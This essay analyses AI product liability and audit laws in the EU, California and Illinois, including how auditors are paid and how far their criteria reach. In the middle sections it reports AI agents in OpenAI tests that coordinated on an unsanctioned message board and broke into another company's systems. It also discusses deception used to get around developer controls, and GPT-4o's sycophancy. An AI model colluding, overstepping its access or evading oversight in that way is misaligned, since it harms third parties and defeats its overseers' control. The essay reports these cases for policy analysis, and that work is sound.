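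Without that standard, each side can choose a comparison that suits it. The claimant's expert might compare the app with a specialist nurse, while the company's expert might compare it with patients who work out their own doses. Both comparisons are reasonable. The claimant may also have to pay for his expert before he knows whether he will win.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the directive says the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. He does not have to explain how the AI works. The presumption helps him most with causation, for example if nobody can trace why the app recommended nine units. It helps less with showing that an error rate of two in 1,000 is likely to be a defect, because the court still needs to know what rate would have been acceptable.

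A standard could also help the company, because if the app had met it, the claimant would have to persuade the court that people were entitled to expect more than the standard required.

### Faults that nobody could have discovered

A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the company controlled the product. Showing that the company itself did not know about the defect is not enough. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, but its researchers were already studying the problem, so this defence would probably have failed.

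The defence is somewhat more credible when standards are missing, because a company can argue that the field had no accepted way to look for the fault. A claimant can respond by citing published research, which often describes a fault years before a standards committee agrees on a test. EU countries can also keep existing national rules that deny companies the defence.

Because a company can be liable even if it was careful, it cannot protect itself by completing a checklist. It has to make the product safer or accept the cost of claims. But the disclosure rules could discourage thorough testing, because test records may later help a claimant and a company that skips a test has no bad result to hand over. Courts could discourage skipping tests by treating the absence of an obvious test as evidence against the company.

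### How California's SB 813 changed

California enacted SB 813, but the final law offers developers much less than the original bill did. The first version would have given developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for outside certification, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a rewritten version, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

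| | March 2025 bill | June 2026 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies | Private bodies approved by the attorney general | AI auditors, with a higher tier for specialists | Auditors whom a state agency designates as "independent verification organizations" |
| Who sets the criteria | Each body, in a plan the attorney general cannot modify | A new state commission of seven members | The agency sets criteria for verifiers, who propose their own methods |
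| Benefit in court | Immunity for certified AI, except for intentional misconduct | None in the committee's summary | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

The Senate committee objected to the immunity, giving the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee warned that users of certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, since they would be liable only for intentional misconduct. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had been careful, which an injured person could try to rebut. The final law includes neither the immunity nor the presumption.

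Under the final law, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving verifiers. It must consider whether verifiers have enough technical experts, can assess an AI system's risks, and are free from the control of the companies they assess. Applicants must also disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency can suspend or remove a verifier for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

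No company has to hire a verifier. If a company does and is later sued over harm caused by its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This benefit may be small, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed meaningful safety standards, as Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, pointed out in 2025. A verified developer may gain more from customers who trust the verifier. An audit could also help the injured person, if the verifier warned of the fault and the developer did nothing.

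Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from certain audits after that, as Xinhua reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Two months later, a report for the governor recommended compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, against minimum standards that the state would set. It also recommended a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

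### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has already made audits compulsory for the largest developers through SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three apply to developers of "frontier" models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue face heavier duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the main requirements.

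| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Serious incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
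| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, but Latham & Watkins lists no audit requirement for New York. California's SB 53 originally required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them and raised the revenue threshold to address opposition, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

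Illinois's auditors will assess whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. They get access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. Their report must explain any significant failure to comply and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

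An audit like this can show that a company did what it promised, but not that the promise was good enough. If a developer's framework requires two weeks of cybersecurity tests before each release, the auditor can check the dates and results, and would catch a team that stopped after three days. But the same team would pass if the framework required only three days. The law requires each framework to cover subjects such as risk thresholds and safeguards, but the developer decides where to set the thresholds.

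The laws also concern "catastrophic" risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades human control. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself falls far short of this definition. If he died, a family in the EU could bring a product liability claim, but Illinois's auditors would have no duty to look for the fault.

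Developers may not have to report even a dramatic incident. The AI agents that broke into another company's systems during OpenAI's tests in July 2026 apparently injured nobody. For an incident without injuries or catastrophic damage, Illinois requires a report only if a model used deception to get around its developer's controls and thereby showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. People could disagree about whether the break-in met that test, and the developer would be the first to judge.

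### Paying the auditor

California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315 both let a developer pay the organisation that checks it, but prohibit payments that depend on the result. The Illinois bill also prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

Under these rules, an auditor still has a financial interest in keeping its client. If an audit costs $3 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the work for five more years, a critical report could cost it $15 million in future fees. The Senate committee feared a race to the bottom under the first version of SB 813, because private certifiers could compete for business by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

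Auditors may depend on developers for access to models as well as fees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's July incident using about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. It used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR's August report, "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration", was still unflattering. It described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. A dependent investigator can therefore publish unfavorable findings, though one case does not show how often others would.

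Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a shared pool of money. A state could also assign an auditor to each developer, which would stop developers from looking for a lenient one. Either change would make auditors less likely to lose income for writing a critical report. Auditors would still need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can give them full access to an unreleased model.

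### Auditing without agreed criteria

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In financial auditing, such standards govern how an auditor gathers evidence and stays independent, but they do not specify how to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* argues that the law leaves open who will perform the audits. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack formal auditing experience.

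Technology trade groups made a similar complaint about AB 1405, calling the present system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The Business Software Alliance added that California would create its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but the dates support part of their case. Illinois's audits begin on 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria for verifiers are due and a year before California must open its register of auditors.

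Auditors do not need a new safety standard to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether its public summary matches the results, and whether managers overruled the safety staff. Such an audit could have answered several disputed questions about GPT-4o's launch, including who refused extra time for testing. Judging whether the tests were adequate is harder. If two auditors use different methods, a developer that passes one audit may be less safe than a developer that fails the other.

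Waiting for complete standards also has a drawback, because auditors learn what to measure partly by doing audits. Anthropic argued in 2024 that developers and governments should try out a testing system and improve it before making it compulsory. The California Chamber of Commerce preferred established standards bodies, which can draw on thousands of specialists, and doubted that seven commissioners could judge AI in fields from health care to transport. But such bodies can take a long time, as they have in the EU. California's final law falls between these positions, since verifiers propose methods and the agency must revise its criteria as technology and best practice change.

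### Harm that money cannot undo

Product liability can deter a company before it releases a product, if the company expects to pay for injuries. The Senate committee argued that liability gives companies a financial reason to test their products and keep monitoring them. But compensation cannot undo a death, and a lawsuit may end years after the company has replaced the model. The committee's analysis also quotes a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, that waiting for concrete harm before regulating advanced AI would almost certainly mean acting too late.

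Deterrence also fails if the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the start-up can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. It would not pay $2 million for a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would save the public five times that amount in expected damage. Even if the law set liability at the level Choi and colleagues recommend, the company could not pay more than it owns.

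Compulsory insurance would be one answer. An insurer would want to know about the missing safeguard before setting the premium, and could charge the start-up more for leaving it out. But insurers have little past data for estimating the risk of a rare AI disaster, and might refuse to cover it.

The Product Liability Directive helps some victims of insolvent companies. If a start-up built its product on a large company's model and a defect in that model caused the harm, the victim can claim against the large company too. Countries may also use funds to compensate victims who cannot recover from anyone else, but a fund that pays a start-up's debts does not make the start-up more careful.

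Audits can catch a danger earlier, and they do not depend on how much the company could pay in damages. But the penalty for skipping one must be large enough. If an audit costs $3 million, a developer that skips it once would save $2 million even after paying Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Damage to its reputation, or the risk that the attorney general finds more than one violation, might still deter it.

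Some lawmakers have treated safety procedures as a replacement for liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. This would give companies a reason to write the documents but less reason to worry about what they left out. Audits and liability work better together, since a court can consider harms that the auditor missed.

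### Common rules and large companies

If every large developer has to pay for an audit, none can undercut its rivals by skipping one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate across the country, including in those three states. A developer would gain little by moving its headquarters to a state with weaker rules. Illinois law requires the audits, whereas companies accepted outside auditors voluntarily under the White House accord.

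OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's law. OpenAI also supported SB 813 and AB 1405, and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. By June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted qualified outsiders to test powerful models and regulators to have the power to block unsafe ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision four months earlier to drop its promise to pause even if rivals did not, because a legal duty would bind those rivals too.

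OpenAI and Anthropic may also have a self-interested reason to support such rules. A $3 million audit would cost 0.6% of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, but only 0.03% for one with $10 billion. Larger companies can keep specialist staff for auditors to interview and book the few qualified auditors early. Voluntary verification under SB 813 could favour them too, because a start-up that cannot afford an audit would have none to show a court or a customer.

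Large companies may also influence what the auditors look for. SB 813 requires its working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, and competitors may expose each other's attempts to win favourable rules. But the companies could also agree on tests that all of them already pass and that would be expensive for a newcomer with a different method. The law allows the agency to consult start-ups and consumer groups, among others, but does not require it to consult either.

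The $500 million threshold spares small developers the cost of compulsory audits, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. If it trains the model efficiently, as DeepSeek reportedly did with R1, the model may also fall below the computing threshold. The November recommendations in California would close this gap by applying minimum standards to all AI companies. However, companies with far less revenue would then bear the whole cost of compliance, unless the state scaled testing to the danger of the product or paid for some of it.
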